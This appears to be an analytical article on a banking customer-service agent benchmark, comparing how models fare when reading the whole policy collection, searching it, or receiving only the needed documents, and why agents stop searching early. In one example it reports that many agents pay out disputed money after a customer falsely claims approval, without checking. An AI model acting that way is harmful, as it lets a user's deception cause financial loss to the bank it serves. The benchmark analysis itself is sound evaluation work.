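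| Model | Whole collection in the prompt | BM25 | Qwen3 embeddings | Terminal | Only the needed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 11.9% | 24.5% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | did not fit | 17.8% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.1% | 13.7% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | not tested | 9.5% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 15.7% |

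### Full prompting did worst

All three models that read the whole collection did worse than when they searched it, although the drop was small for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 solved less than half as many tasks by reading the collection as it did with the terminal.

GPT-5.2's successes with the whole collection in its prompt were also mostly luck. Shi and colleagues ran each task four times and report how often a model succeeds twice in a row. With everything in the prompt, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 11.9% of single attempts but twice in a row only 2.2% of the time, so the chance that a success would repeat was 19% (2.2 divided by 11.9). With the terminal, it was 66%.

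This goes against the rough estimate for RuleWorld, which suggested that a strong model might do better by reading all 10,000 rules than by relying on a poor search. The two rule sets are about the same length in tokens, but these agents can search again when the results are bad. The distractors are probably another difference, since a bank with dozens of similar accounts has many rules that nearly apply.

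The choice of search engine hardly mattered. Averaged over six models, agents solved 17.0% of tasks with BM25, 17.1% with the Qwen3 embeddings and 19.2% with the terminal. Returning 5 or 20 documents per search instead of 10 made no significant difference either. An agent can make up for a weak search engine by rewording its query, though this takes more searches.

Searching was expensive, though. With the terminal, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $4.36 per task and took about three minutes, while GPT-5.2 cost $2.15 and took 26 minutes. When the prompt contained only the needed documents, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $1.05 per task and GPT-5.2 cost $0.24.

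### Finding the policies and applying them

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 15 points higher when it was given the needed documents than when it searched for them through the terminal, and GPT-5.2 scored 7 points higher. Even with the documents, the two models failed 60% and 67% of the tasks, respectively, so most of the failures would remain if the search were perfect. Similarly, on RuleWeaver, MiniMax-M2.7 lost most of its points with only the five needed rules in its prompt.

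The comparison probably overstates how much better search alone could help, because when the prompt contains only the needed documents, the agent can also infer that each one matters. An agent that sees the 14-day policy among 19 documents has a strong hint to check the age of the accounts, which it wouldn't have if the policy appeared among dozens of search results.

Misread policies cause only some of the remaining failures. In one task, the customer falsely claims that the bank has approved all of their disputes, and many agents pay out the money without checking. The scoring is also strict. If each of 9.5 tool calls had to be right and errors were independent, an agent with a 40% success rate would be getting about 91% of its calls right.

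Newer models do much better. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from the test's developer, reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which could use BM25, embeddings and a terminal together. GPT-5.5 solved 20.6% of the tasks on all four attempts, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.2 with the terminal. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same banking test, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These three models had to find the documents themselves, yet they scored higher than the best model from early 2026 did when it was given the documents. Some of the rise may come from differences in setup.

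### When to stop searching

An agent can stop searching because it has a good answer, without knowing that another rule would change it. In one of the banking tasks, the owner of a design studio wants a business checking account and a business savings account that meet requirements such as no overdraft fees and mobile deposits of $10,000 a day. Three accounts of each kind meet all her requirements, so an agent could recommend any of them and seem to have done its job. But the right recommendation depends on the bank's current promotions, which she never mentions. An agent that looks for them must also notice that some of the notices expired two days earlier.

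The best evidence of how often agents stop searching too early is the share of needed documents they never opened. Although they could search without limit, Claude Opus 4.5 left 38% of the needed text unread with the terminal and about 42% of the needed documents with the search engines. GPT-5.2 left about 55% unread, or around 70% with reasoning off. Stopping early doesn't explain all of these omissions, because an agent that makes a wrong move at the start may never reach the part of the conversation where the other documents matter.

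Shi and colleagues also had language models explain the failed attempts and sorted the explanations into groups. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions. In a typical case, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent assumes the customer means credit cards and never checks the other accounts. This group also includes agents that searched too much. Some failures in other groups, such as doing things in the wrong order, may have started because the agent hadn't read a policy. The share of failures caused by not knowing a rule could therefore be higher or lower than 23%.

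Agents that search more do not necessarily find more of the documents they need. GPT-5.2 made 17 to 20 searches per task with the search engines and found about 44% of the needed documents, while Claude Opus 4.5 made about nine and found 58%. According to Sierra, GPT-5.5 makes less than half as many searches as GPT-5.2. Weak agents tend to search once at the start and work from what they find, while strong ones search again when the customer says something new. For example, GPT-5.5 looked up the procedure for passing the case to a human when a customer became frustrated.

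That habit depends on something in the conversation prompting a search, and the design studio's owner says nothing that would. A table of contents might help. In the terminal condition, the files included an index of every document's title, so an agent could come across a promotion notice without thinking to search for one. This may partly explain why the terminal did best on average, although Shi and colleagues attribute its advantage to how strategically the models read what they find.

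The RLM's recursive calls allow a more thorough approach, in which a cheap model reads every rule and reports any that might apply. At GPT-5-mini's price of about 25 cents per million tokens, one pass over the bank's documents would cost 5 cents, far less than the agents spent on searching. One pass over five million rules would cost $25. A chain may need a new pass for each hop, so a question with four hops could cost about $100. Neither paper tests this approach on a set of rules, and the cheap model could read the exception and still overlook it.
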